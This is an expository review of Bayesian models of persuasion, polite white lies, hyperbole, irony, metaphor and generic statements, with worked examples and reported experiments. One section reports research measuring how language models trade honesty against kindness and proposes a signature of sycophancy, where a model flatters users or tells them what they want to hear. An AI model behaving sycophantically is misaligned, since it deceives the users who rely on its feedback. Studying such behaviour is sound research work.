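Suppose someone shows you one of the five sticks, and you think she is equally likely to have picked it at random or to have chosen her longest to get you to say that the average length is above 5. If she shows a 9, the probability that she is a persuader rises to 0.80, because a persuader shows a 9 whenever she has one. The probability that the average is above 5 still rises, to 0.70. If she shows a 6, the probability that she is a persuader falls to 0.41, but that is still high enough to lower the probability that the average is above 5 to 0.33.

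What else a listener can infer depends on what he already knows. Scontras and colleagues describe work in which a model could infer a speaker's likely goals from the true state and her words, or the true state from her goals and her words. If you later see that the five sticks were 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9, and she showed you the 9, the probability that she was a persuader is 5/6. A listener who can check some of a speaker's claims can therefore learn how to interpret the rest.

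A speaker who foresees this may hold back her best evidence to seem fair, which researchers call the strong evidence effect. In the earlier example, the 9 is still her most persuasive stick, since an 8 would raise the probability of "above" only to 0.53, so she has a reason to hold the 9 back only if she also cares about being seen as biased. Barnett and colleagues model this concern as a separate penalty. Adding such speakers to the model improved its fit to their data on one measure and made no difference on another.

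This complicates their division of participants into sceptical and literal listeners. Some of those who expected a weaker stick explained that a contestant might "show some variation to gain trust". They were unmoved by a weak stick, as a literal listener would be, but they may have been reasoning one step further than the sceptics.

Reasoning a little about a speaker may also lead to worse judgments than ignoring the speaker. Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, simulated readers of political statements that fact-checkers had rated. On statements that attributed a claim to somebody, readers who ignored the attribution had an average error of 0.45, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). Readers who took the attribution as weak evidence for the claim, because people tend to assert what is true, did worse, at 0.51.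 Readers who also considered why the speaker would make the claim did best, at 0.34.

Madhyastha suggests that teaching people to notice attributions without questioning motives could make them easier to deceive. That goes well beyond the evidence, since the readers were simulated and the program identified attributions by counting words such as "claims". The readers who questioned motives also had a slightly higher error than the others on direct statements (0.44 against 0.41). They may have been more inclined to disbelieve everything, which would help on attributed claims if more of those were false.

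## Polite speech and white lies

People also mislead one another out of kindness. Suppose you read a poem aloud and ask a friend what she thought of it. She thought it was terrible, but she says it wasn't bad, or even that it was great. If the point of talking is to pass on information, these are strange answers, since the first is vague and the second is false. You may well still work out what she thinks, because you know that people tend to be kind about poems.

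*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) extends the RSA model to cover both a speaker's choice of words and a listener's interpretation of them. The speaker wants to inform the listener, to make the listener feel good, and to come across as someone who cares about both. In an earlier version of the model, presented in *Talking with tact*, the speaker had only the first two goals.

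### Trading information for kindness

Let w be the number of hearts, out of some maximum, that the poem deserves. Let V(w) be how much the listener would like to deserve that many, which Yoon and colleagues set equal to the number of hearts. A speaker who cares only about informing and being kind has this utility:

U(u, w) = φ × log L₀(w given u) + (1−φ) × (average of V(w) for L₀ after u) − cost(u)

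The weight φ runs from 0, for a speaker who only wants to be kind, to 1, for one who only wants to inform. The kindness term doesn't depend on the poem's real quality, because undeserved praise pleases a literal listener as much as deserved praise.

In the basic RSA model, speakers never tell white lies, because a false sentence has a utility of minus infinity. Yoon and colleagues avoid this by treating meaning as a matter of degree. They asked 51 people which phrases fitted which ratings, and used the answers to estimate how well each phrase describes each rating. A speaker can then call a terrible poem "good", even though the word describes it very poorly.

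For a small example, suppose that poems deserve 0, 1 or 2 hearts equally often, and that a literal listener would believe the following after each phrase:

| Phrase | 0 hearts | 1 heart | 2 hearts | Average hearts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| "not amazing" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| "good" | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 1.68 |

If your poem deserves 0 hearts and the model doesn't penalize any words, "terrible" has the highest utility when φ is above 0.45, "not amazing" when φ is between 0.25 and 0.45, and "good" when φ is below 0.25. The next table compares three friends, with α set at 4. Its last two columns show what you should conclude if you know which friend is speaking.

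| Friend | Says "terrible" of a 0-heart poem | Says "not amazing" | Says "good" | Probability of 0 hearts after "not amazing" | Probability of 0 hearts after "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind (φ = 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Tactful (φ = 0.35) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Frank (φ = 0.8) | 0.82 | 0.18 | under 0.001 | 0.24 | under 0.001 |

The kind friend calls nearly every poem good, so her praise barely changes the probability of 0 hearts from its initial one third. "Not amazing" almost always means that the poem was terrible when the tactful friend says it, but usually means that the poem deserved one heart when the frank friend does.

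If you don't know how kind your friend is, you have to infer that as well. Suppose she is equally likely to be the kind friend or the frank one. Hearing "good" raises the probability that she is the kind one to 0.67, and lowers the probability of 0 hearts only to 0.21. "Terrible" is easier to interpret, since hearing it leaves you 98% sure that she is frank and nearly certain that the poem was bad.

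### Seeming both kind and honest

Your friend can anticipate these inferences about her character. The full model therefore has her reason about a pragmatic listener, L₁, who infers both the quality of the poem and the value of φ behind her words:

U(u, w) = ω_inf × log L₁(w given u) + ω_soc × (average of V(w) for L₁ after u) + ω_pres × log L₁(φ given u) − cost(u)

The three ω weights, which add up to one, represent how much the speaker cares about informing you, about pleasing you, and about how she comes across. φ is the mixture of honesty and kindness that she wants you to see in her, which may differ from her actual mixture.

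This goal gives her an extra reason to be indirect. Suppose you think your friend is equally likely to be kind, tactful or frank. The probability that she is tactful rises from 0.33 to 0.43 if she says "not amazing", and falls slightly if she says "terrible" or "good". A speaker who wants to seem frank should instead criticize more harshly than one who just wants to inform. Yoon and colleagues speculate that a group whose members all want to seem frank could become overly critical.

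They preregistered their analysis and tested the model online with 202 people in the United States. Participants read, for example, that Bob had given a poem recital and asked Ann how it was, and they saw how many hearts out of three Ann thought it deserved. They also read whether Ann wanted to give accurate feedback, make Bob feel good, or do both. They then completed her answer by choosing "It was" or "It wasn't" and one of "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing". Each person saw all 12 combinations of goal and rating.

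When Ann wanted to be both kind and informative about a bad performance, people chose negations such as "It wasn't terrible" more often than when she had only one of those goals. The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in their choices, compared with 92% for a version without the self-presentation goal and 83% for one with only the goal of informing. Leaving out the direct wish to please lowered the figure only to 96%, but the data were at least 50,000 times more probable under the full model than under this version, even after a penalty for the full model's extra flexibility. Only the full model reproduced the strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" when the performance deserved no hearts and Ann had both goals.

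That ratio probably overstates the evidence, because the model gives everyone the same weights and so treats one person's 12 answers as if they came from 12 people. The best-fitting weights were:

| Ann's stated goal | Inform (ω_inf) | Please (ω_soc) | Self-presentation (ω_pres) | Honesty she projects (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate feedback | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Make Bob feel good | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
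| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Self-presentation has the largest weight throughout, though the instructions never mentioned it. This doesn't show that politeness is mostly about self-presentation. The terms have different units (one is in hearts and the others are logarithms of probabilities), so their weights don't show how much each goal matters. Participants were also predicting which of eight answers a fictional Ann would give a fictional Bob, not giving feedback to a real poet themselves.

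### White lies that deceive and white lies that don't

Guests thank their host for a lovely evening whether or not they enjoyed it. If everyone says this after every dinner, the thanks have a likelihood ratio close to one, and a host who knows the custom isn't deceived. The kind friend's "good" works in almost the same way. Departing from the custom is still informative, so her "not amazing" doubles the probability that the poem deserved no hearts.

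Yoon and colleagues derive such phrases from the speaker's goals, but people also copy the polite forms they hear around them. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* combines the two influences in one model.

A white lie deceives a listener who thinks the speaker is franker than she is. If you mistake the kind friend for the frank one, her "good" will leave you practically certain that a terrible poem wasn't terrible. Mistaking the frank friend for the kind one also misleads you. When she calls a poem good, you should be 70% sure that it deserves two hearts, but you will be only 34% sure, and she has no easy way to make you believe her sincere praise. If you mistake the frank friend for the tactful one, her "not amazing" will make you 85% sure that the poem was terrible, when you should be only 24% sure.

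In this model, a falsehood counts against the speaker only through its effect on the listener's beliefs about the poem or about her. Economists have tested whether people also dislike lying itself. In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2012) distinguish altruistic white lies, which help the listener at the liar's expense, from Pareto white lies, which help both. In one of their games, the sender knew that a die had landed on 2 and reported a number to the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then picked a number. Both players got $20 if he picked 2 and $30 if he picked anything else, but only the sender knew this. Although a lie seemed better for both players, 35% of senders told the truth, which Erat and Gneezy took as evidence of a pure aversion to lying.

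That conclusion assumes that the senders expected the receiver to believe them. In *Who never tells a lie?*, Vanberg repeated the game with 106 senders and asked what they expected the receiver to do. Of the 32 who told the truth, 24 thought the receiver would pick a different number, which would give both players the larger payment. Vanberg then had 36 students play repeatedly in pairs, with both players knowing that they would always be paid the same. Senders nearly always expected the receiver to follow their message, and they lied whenever a wrong guess paid more. In another version, receivers could announce their plans. Two said they would ignore the message when a wrong guess paid more, and their partners told them the truth.

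People are much less willing to tell a lie that helps someone else when it costs them money. Capraro (2018), in *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games*, combined data from many such games. When a lie would have helped both players, 26% of men and 29% of women told the truth. When it would have helped the other player at the sender's expense, 76% of men and 83% of women did. It is unclear how much of the truth-telling in the second case reflects honesty, because the truth also paid the sender more and left the two players with more equal amounts.

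In an experiment reported in *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues, 2015), a player could help another by telling a lie that cost the liar one cent. The truth gave each player 10 cents, and the lie gave the liar 9 cents and the other player 30. Most people still told the truth. People who behaved more altruistically in other games were more willing to tell this lie, so a listener who discovers it has some reason to think better of the liar.

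These results fit the polite speech model fairly well, since Vanberg's senders chose their words for their effect and showed no attachment to the truth for its own sake. But the wider evidence is mixed. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (2020) reviews 13 studies, most of which found some aversion to lies that help both sides. In its own coin-tossing experiment, people in Britain and China exaggerated a little but were reluctant to tell the lie that paid the most. Vanberg suggests that in some such studies people were really lying to the experimenter, whom they may have thought they were harming. None of these games involves hurt feelings, so they are only indirect evidence about polite speech.

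### Measuring tact in language models

The polite speech model reduces a set of answers to a few weights, so researchers can also use it to describe how a language model balances honesty against kindness. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave Yoon and colleagues' scenarios, with ratings from one to five stars, to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They estimated the weights that best explained the models' choices among the same eight answers.

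With no instructions about goals, models that reasoned before answering projected more honesty than models that did not, with φ about 0.2 higher. Something other than reasoning may explain the difference, because the comparison was between different models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini. Giving the same model a larger reasoning budget made no significant difference. Instructions to be informative or to make someone feel good moved the weights in the expected directions, and by much more than they had for people.

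Murthy and colleagues also propose a signature of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. The signature is a low φ, a high weight on self-presentation, and low weights on informing and pleasing. On this account, a sycophant cares more about seeming kind than about the user. The researchers found this pattern in models they had told to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. This is weak support because those models were following an instruction. Murthy and colleagues say that models trained to be sycophantic would provide a better test.

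Murthy and colleagues also tracked two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while training them further on examples of preferred answers. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training. Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama did with every training method and dataset. The choice of dataset had a smaller effect. A dataset designed to reward truthfulness and following instructions produced more weight on informing than one that emphasized harmlessness.

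The estimated weights predicted new answers with about half the error of random weights, but random weights are a weak baseline. The estimated weights also describe only how a model comments on somebody's work. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can praise a user without agreeing with him, and vice versa. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that warmth and politeness count as sycophancy only when they make an answer less truthful or less sound. By that standard, a low φ isn't enough to call a model sycophantic, because the kind friend's "good" does no harm to a listener who knows her.

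Understanding other people's white lies is a separate skill. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could follow conversations containing white lies and explain the motives for the lies. It found that leading models of the time did substantially worse than people.

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) had 156 people and three language models write their own replies to Yoon and colleagues' scenarios instead of choosing from a fixed list. Of the 527 replies that described the work with a simple adjective, only 35 used a negation such as "wasn't terrible", so negation, which was central to the original experiment, is a small part of how people and models are polite. When the work had a low rating, the language models often paired a compliment with a suggestion.

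Other people preferred the models' replies to the human ones 66% of the time. But when the work was good, people hedged less and praised more, while the models kept hedging. Zhao and Hawkins worry that readers will take hedged praise as more negative than it is. They didn't test this, but the polite speech model predicts it for a reader who assumes that hedges are meant to soften bad news.

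## Exaggeration, irony and metaphor

Unlike someone telling a white lie, who usually hopes the listener will believe it or at least let it pass, someone who exaggerates hopes not to be taken literally. Suppose you ask a friend whether her new kettle was expensive, and she says it cost a thousand dollars. She doesn't want you to believe that figure, but she does want you to conclude that she paid too much. Her answer is good evidence of how she feels about the price, though poor evidence of what the price was.

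The basic RSA model doesn't allow false statements, and the graded meanings of the polite speech model don't help, because a thousand dollars isn't a loose description of fifty. *Nonliteral understanding of number words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014) keeps the literal meanings exact and changes the speaker's goal. She may be telling you about the price, her feelings or both, and you don't know which. Linguists call this topic the "question under discussion".

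### Which question she is answering

Let s be the price, a whether the speaker thinks it too high, and q the question she is answering. A literal listener believes whatever price he hears, and works out from general knowledge how somebody who had paid that much would feel. The speaker's utility is:

U(u, s, a, q) = log L₀(true answer to q given u) − cost(u)

If q concerns only her feelings, a false price does no harm as long as it leaves the literal listener with the right idea of how she feels. The pragmatic listener then infers the price and the feeling together:

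L₁(s, a given u) is proportional to P(s) × P(a given s) × (sum over q of P(q) × S(u given s, a, q))

Suppose a kettle costs $50 with probability 0.80, $200 with probability 0.19 and $1,000 with probability 0.01. The chance that a buyer thinks it too expensive is 0.1, 0.5 and 1 at these prices. Your friend can name any of the three, α is 1, words cost nothing, and the three questions are equally likely. If her answer has to convey the price, she must give the true one. If it has to convey only that she is annoyed, she says "$1,000" five times in eight, because that price would best convince a literal listener of it. You can therefore hear "$1,000" in three ways, with these relative weights:

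- The kettle cost $50 and she is conveying annoyance: 0.80 × 0.1 × 0.625 = 0.050.
- The kettle cost $200 and she is conveying annoyance: 0.19 × 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.059.
- The kettle cost $1,000, whichever question she is answering: 0.01 × 1 × (1 + 1 + 0.625) = 0.026.

| What she says | $50 | $200 | $1,000 | She thinks it too expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.185 |
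| "$50" | 0.97 | 0.03 | under 0.001 | 0.08 |
| "$200" | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.004 | 0.34 |
| "$1,000" | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 1 |

Her remark favors the kettle really having cost $1,000 by a likelihood ratio of about 24, which isn't enough to overcome prior odds of 99 to 1 against. It does show that she was not content with the price, because in this example nobody who was content would say it. The probability that she was talking only about her feelings rises from 0.33 to 0.85.

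The same approach explains why people take round numbers loosely, which linguists call the pragmatic halo. Kao and colleagues assume that a speaker may want to convey either the exact price or the nearest round figure, and that sharp numbers such as 1,001 take more effort to say. A speaker who wants to give only a rough figure will then usually say "$1,000" whether the price is $1,000 or $1,001. If those are the only possible prices, each equally likely, and the speaker is equally likely to want to be exact or rough, then with the effort values that Kao and colleagues fitted to their data, "$1,001" is exactly right with probability 0.93, and "$1,000" with probability only 0.68.

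### Kettles, watches and laptops

To measure the priors, Kao and colleagues asked 30 people how likely an electric kettle, a watch and a laptop were to cost various amounts from about $50 to about $10,000. Another 30 rated how likely a buyer was to find each price too expensive. In the main experiment, 120 people read stories in which a friend asks a buyer whether something was expensive and the buyer names a price. They then rated how likely each possible price was.

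The less plausible a price was for an item, the more readily people took it as an exaggeration. They also interpreted sharp numbers more exactly than round ones. Across all combinations of stated and possible price, the model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings. A version of the model in which the speaker could only be talking about the exact price produced only literal interpretations. A version that gave all prices equal prior probability did not reproduce the pattern of exaggeration.

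In another experiment, 160 people learned both the real price and what the buyer had said. They thought him more likely to be unhappy with a given price if he had overstated it. In the kettle example, if you know that your friend paid $50, the probability that she thinks it too much is 0.08 when she says "$50" and 1 when she says "$1,000". The model's predictions correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.78. The ratings were noisy, and those from two halves of the participants correlated with each other at only 0.83.

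The figure of 0.97 is partly due to an adjustment for people's reluctance to use the ends of a rating scale. Kao and colleagues applied a power transformation to the model's probabilities, with a fitted exponent of 0.25. This turns odds of 81 to 1 into odds of 3 to 1, so the unadjusted probabilities are much more extreme than people's ratings.

### Irony about the weather

The kettle model includes only one feeling, annoyance at the price. Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, tried to extend it to irony and found that irony requires more. For example, a friend might look out at brilliant sunshine and say "The weather is terrible". Kao and Goodman first let the speaker convey either the state of the weather or her valence, meaning whether she felt positive or negative about it. But a pleased speaker has no reason to say "terrible", since a literal listener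 would conclude that she was displeased. In their simulation, the pragmatic listener took the remark literally despite the sunshine.

They then added arousal, which is how strongly someone feels, regardless of whether the feeling is good or bad. Anger and excitement are both high in arousal, and contentment is low. People feel strongly about both terrible and amazing weather, so "terrible" gives a true impression of how strongly your friend feels but a false one of what she feels.

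Suppose the view from the window makes you 90% sure she finds the weather amazing, 9% sure she finds it ordinary and 1% sure she finds it terrible. People who find the weather amazing, ordinary or terrible are pleased with it with probability 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 respectively, and feel strongly about it with probability 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. The table shows what you should conclude.

| | Weather is amazing | She is pleased |
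|---|---|---|
| Before she speaks | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After "terrible", if she may be conveying the weather or her valence | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| After "terrible", if she may also be conveying her arousal | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Kao and Goodman tested the model with nine photographs of weather. The priors came from 49 people, who judged how a person looking at each view would rate the weather and which emotions she would feel. Another 59 people read what she said about the weather and judged what she really thought. The table below shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgments. Its last row estimates the highest correlation any model could achieve, given the noise in the data.

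| Model | Weather | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores what she says and uses only the priors | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Valence only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Best possible | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

A model listener that considered only valence was worse at judging whether the speaker was pleased than one that ignored the speaker. When the model also considered arousal, it performed as well as the data allow.

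Kao and Goodman acknowledge that this account leaves out two older ideas about irony. One is that an ironic speaker echoes something that somebody said or hoped for, such as a forecast of sunshine. The other is that she pretends to be the kind of person who would mean what she says.

### People who are sharks

For metaphor, the questions a speaker might be answering concern the features of a category. *Formalizing the Pragmatics of Metaphor Understanding* (Kao, Bergen and Goodman, 2014) describes a literal listener who hears "John is a shark", believes that John is a fish, and infers that he is probably scary. The sentence is therefore a good choice for a speaker who only wants to convey that John is scary.

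Suppose 90% of sharks and 30% of people are scary, and that the speaker can call John a shark or a person. If she is addressing only whether he is scary, she calls him a shark with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 if he is scary, and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125 if he isn't. If you gave John a 1% chance of being a real shark, hearing her call him one raises that to only about 2%, but it raises the probability that he is scary from 31% to 73%.

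Kao, Bergen and Goodman collected three typical features for each of 32 animals and asked 49 people to interpret metaphors such as "He is a shark". Calling a man scary changed people's beliefs only about whether he was scary, while calling him a shark also made them think he was more dangerous and mean. The metaphor strengthened the belief that he was scary even more when the speaker was answering the question "Is he scary?"

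The fit was weaker than for prices. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with people's ratings, compared with 0.45 for a simple regression on the same priors and context. The reliability of the ratings was about 0.83. The model's largest error was for "He is an ant", where it predicted that listeners would think the man was strong. People probably don't think this because they know the speaker could have said "ox", and adding "ox" to the speaker's options reduced the error. A more awkward problem, which Kao and colleagues mention in a footnote, is that the model doesn't reliably produce metaphorical readings when speaker and listener reason about each other more deeply.

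A listener may also interpret an animal metaphor using features that the animal conspicuously lacks. If you ask whether John is loyal and hear that he is a fox, you might conclude that he is disloyal. *Pragmatics of Metaphor Revisited* (Mayn and Demberg, 2022) derives this prediction from an RSA model in which strikingly untypical features can matter as much as typical ones.

### Choosing the feelings and knowing the facts

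In each of these models, the researchers decide in advance what the speaker might be trying to convey. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) object in *(RSA)²* that researchers have to do this again for each setting, and that people's motives for speaking figuratively are often unclear. For example, a teacher who calls a failing pupil "really sharp" may be frustrated, joking or testing whether the head teacher is paying attention.

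Kao and Goodman have a partial reply, since they found valence and arousal by statistical analysis of people's emotion ratings. Valence accounted for 69% of the variation and arousal for 14%. But they had chosen which seven emotions people rated, dropping fear and surprise from a standard list and adding others.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues propose replacing motives with rhetorical strategies. Their listener considers whether the speaker is being literal, exaggerating, understating or rounding, and interprets the words accordingly. The average error in the probabilities was 0.047 on the kettle data, compared with 0.044 for the original model, and 0.123 on the weather data, compared with 0.128. The weather result isn't a clean comparison, because they trained part of the model on some of the same data and gave it people's ratings of how ironic each remark was. Somebody also has to choose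 the list of strategies, and recognising that a speaker is exaggerating doesn't tell the listener what she feels.

The listener's prior knowledge may explain much of these models' success. In the weather experiment, the priors alone nearly matched people's judgments of the weather. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues combined their method with small language models to interpret short stories, and making the priors uniform cut the average probability of the correct meaning from 0.80 to 0.44. They attribute most of the pragmatic listener's gain to the priors. The speaker's words still matter. Kao and Goodman point out that "The weather is ok", said on a beautiful day, leads their listener to expect ordinary weather, so he doesn't rely only on what he can see.

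Relying on priors is a problem when they are wrong. Suppose your friend collects antique kettles, of which half cost $1,000, a quarter $200 and a quarter $50, and says that one cost "a thousand dollars". A fellow collector puts the probability that this is literally true at 0.93. If you know only about ordinary kettles, you put it at 0.19 and mistake a statement of fact for a joke. Hume's Indian prince could have explained away reports of frost in the same way.

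A sincere mistake can also look like exaggeration, because the model assumes that the speaker knows the price. Suppose 2% of buyers misread the receipt and believe they paid $1,000, whatever they actually paid. When your friend says "$1,000", the probability that she is one of them is 0.28, and the probability that she is exaggerating is 0.58. A listener who doesn't allow for mistakes would count nearly all of the buyers who misread the receipt as exaggerators. The difference matters the next time she gives you a figure, because a habit of exaggerating is little evidence of how carefully she reads receipts.

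The model also assumes that the speaker is honest about her feelings. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* distinguishes honest exaggeration, which clarifies something other than the bare facts, from dishonest exaggeration, which only adds emphasis. A customer who wants a refund has a motive to exaggerate dishonestly, and the persuasion models would give less weight to both the annoyance she expresses and the price she reports.

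### How language models read a thousand dollars

Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, repeated the kettle experiments with GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models took prices too literally, and they reversed the halo effect by taking round numbers more exactly than sharp ones. Yet their estimates of how likely each price was correlated strongly with people's (0.89 to 0.93).

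The researchers then gave each model a worked example about a toaster, with reasoning about typical prices, the speaker's possible goals, or both. The table gives the correlations between the models' interpretations and people's.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Example about goals | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Example about typical prices | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
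| Example about both | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

When Tsvilodub and colleagues instead fed the language models' own priors into Kao's equations, the correlations rose above 0.9. They conclude that the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. That seems right, but the table gives little support to the idea that the models mainly needed help with the speaker's goals, since a reminder about ordinary prices worked better than anything else in the prompt.

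Later models do better, though still much worse than people. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the price task as one of 258 psychology experiments on models released up to April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers accounted for 39% of the variation in people's average answers (a correlation of about 0.62), while the answers of a new group of 30 people accounted for 79%. The same model reached 95% on Yoon and colleagues' polite speech experiment, so it has no general difficulty with indirect language.

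One of the largest gaps between models and people involved a man who says that his new laptop cost $51. People gave that price a probability of about 19% and spread the rest over figures up to about $1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 100% every time, and GPT-5.2 gave it about 80% on average. Claude Opus 4.7 gave it more than 90% in half its attempts and treated all ten prices as equally likely in the other half. Wu and colleagues selected this case because the gap was large, and they measure how closely models match people, not whether the answers are correct. The man might well have bought a cheap second-hand laptop and reported the price accurately, but a probability of 100% rules out the possibility that he was joking, misspoke or left out a zero.

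Language models look better on multiple-choice tests. In a study by Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026, *PILAPS*), Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the intended meaning of 97% of ironic remarks and 98% of metaphors in short English stories written for the study, and 95% of ironic remarks in dialogue from a television comedy. Llama 3.3 70B got 65% of the ironic remarks right in the stories and 48% in the dialogue. In the dialogue, literal readings made up a larger share of the models' mistakes than of people's. These tests include the correct interpretation among four or five options, whereas a listener who hears that a kettle cost a thousand dollars has to work out the likely price himself.

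## Generic statements

A generic statement is a generalization without a quantifier such as "some", "most" or "all". For example, someone who tells you that "mosquitoes carry malaria" gives no figure, so you have to work out how many mosquitoes she means.

Whether a generic sounds true depends little on how common the property is. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak et al., 2022) points out that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. People also accept "ducks lay eggs" but not "ducks are female", even though there are more female ducks than egg-laying ones.

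A truthful generic can therefore leave you with a false belief. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) give the example "parrots carry psittacosis". If you had never heard of this disease, you would probably conclude that most parrots have it. A vet might say the sentence knowing that only a few do, and most people would still call it true.

### What people accept and what they infer

In 2010 Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman used invented animals to compare how people interpret generics with when they accept them as true. Some participants read that "lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what share of lorches had them. Others learned the share, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and judged whether the generic was true. According to Cella and colleagues, the first group put the share at about 95% on average, while the average share at which the second group accepted the generic was about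 70%.

The 70% is the average of all the levels at which a participant called the generic true, not the lowest of them. A participant who accepted the generic from 50% upwards would score 70%, and one who accepted it at all five levels would score 50%. Some participants accepted generics even at 10%.

Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, object that this scoring also hid a gap for other sentences. In the 2010 study "most" seemed to have no gap, with averages of 78% inferred and 77% accepted. But anyone who takes "most" to mean "more than half" would accept it at 70% and 90%, and so average 80%. Reuter and colleagues instead asked people directly for the minimum percentage that would make each sentence true. They found gaps of around 10 points for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". The gap was not significant for generics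 about plain properties, but it was for generics about dangerous properties.

People in this study also set a higher minimum for generics than for "most", which is hard to reconcile with accepting generics at 10%. Asking for a minimum may prompt people to define the sentence strictly, whereas a true-or-false question shows what they would accept. The true-or-false question seems closer to ordinary listening, which makes it more relevant to how rumours spread.

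Reuter and colleagues attribute the gap to how people normally use these sentences. If your flatmate asks you to buy some apples and you bring back one, you have arguably met the request, but she won't be pleased. Listeners similarly assume a typical case rather than the weakest one that would make the sentence true.

### A threshold nobody states

Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, turn this flexibility into a model. Let p be the prevalence, the share of a kind's members that have the property. "Most dogs bark" means that p is above one half. On their account, "dogs bark" means that p is above some threshold, but the sentence leaves the threshold open. The listener treats every threshold from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that the threshold lies below p is then p itself, so hearing the generic multiplies the prior probability of each prevalence by that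 prevalence:

L(p given the generic) = p × P(p) / m

The prior P(p) reflects how common the property is in other kinds of the same sort, and m is the average prevalence across those kinds.

Suppose a property has a prevalence of 0.01 in 95% of animal kinds and 0.3 in the other 5%. You then hear the generic about a kind you know nothing about. The likelihood ratio for the higher prevalence is 0.3/0.01 = 30, which turns prior odds of 1 to 19 into 30 to 19. The probability of the higher prevalence rises from 5% to about 61%, and the expected prevalence rises from about 0.025 to 0.19. You have learned a lot, but you should still think that most members of the kind lack the property.

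To model whether people accept a generic, Tessler and Goodman use a rational speech act speaker who either says it to this listener or stays silent. Silence leaves the listener's prior unchanged, so their equations reduce to a simple rule:

odds of saying the generic = (p/m)^α

The speaker tends to make the generic statement if the property is more common in this kind than in the average kind. The table uses Tessler and Goodman's rough prevalences and their fitted α of 2.47, but the averages for other kinds are invented.

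| Generic | Prevalence in this kind | Average across kinds | Chance of accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 5% | 1% | 0.98 |
| Robins lay eggs | 50% | 20% | 0.91 |
| Robins are female | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Sharks don't eat people | 95% | 99% | 0.47 |
| Kangaroos have spots | 5% | 15% | 0.06 |

"Robins are female" comes out as uninformative, not false, because you would have expected half of any bird species to be female anyway.

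The rule can also explain why people accept a generic when few members have the property, yet infer from it that most do. Suppose that in 90% of kinds no members have purple feathers, in 9% of kinds 95% of members have them, and in 1% of kinds 30% of members have them. If you hear that lorches have purple feathers, you should expect about 93% of lorches to have them. Yet a speaker who knew the true share was 30% would choose the generic over silence 95% of the time.

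In the model she has only those two options, but a real speaker could say "some lorches" instead. *Generics and Quantified Generalizations* reports experiments on this choice. Speakers in neutral or cooperative situations reliably picked sentences that implied roughly the right prevalence. When their interests conflicted with the listener's, many picked a sentence that was strictly true but likely to mislead. The gap is therefore most dangerous when the speaker wants to persuade, or when somebody quotes the sentence outside the conversation it was chosen for.

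### Testing the model

Tessler and Goodman asked about 100 people whether they agreed with 30 generics about familiar animals, and 57 others how common each property was in various species. A property's prevalence in the kind itself explained 51% of the variation in agreement. A version of the model with one fixed threshold explained 93%, and the full model 99.8%. The fixed-threshold version missed finer distinctions, such as predicting equally low agreement with "lions lay eggs" and "mosquitoes attack swimmers", although 1% of people agreed with the first and 38% with the second.

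The 99.8% figure slightly overstates the model's fit, because the analysis fitted the prevalence estimates and the agreement together and could have adjusted one to match the other. Tessler and Goodman checked and found that it had hardly done so. A more interesting problem is that participants, on average, estimated that over 16% of mosquitoes have malaria, which is far too high. They may have picked up that belief from hearing the generic. If so, the model's explanation of why people accept the sentence relies partly on a mistaken belief that the sentence helped to cause.

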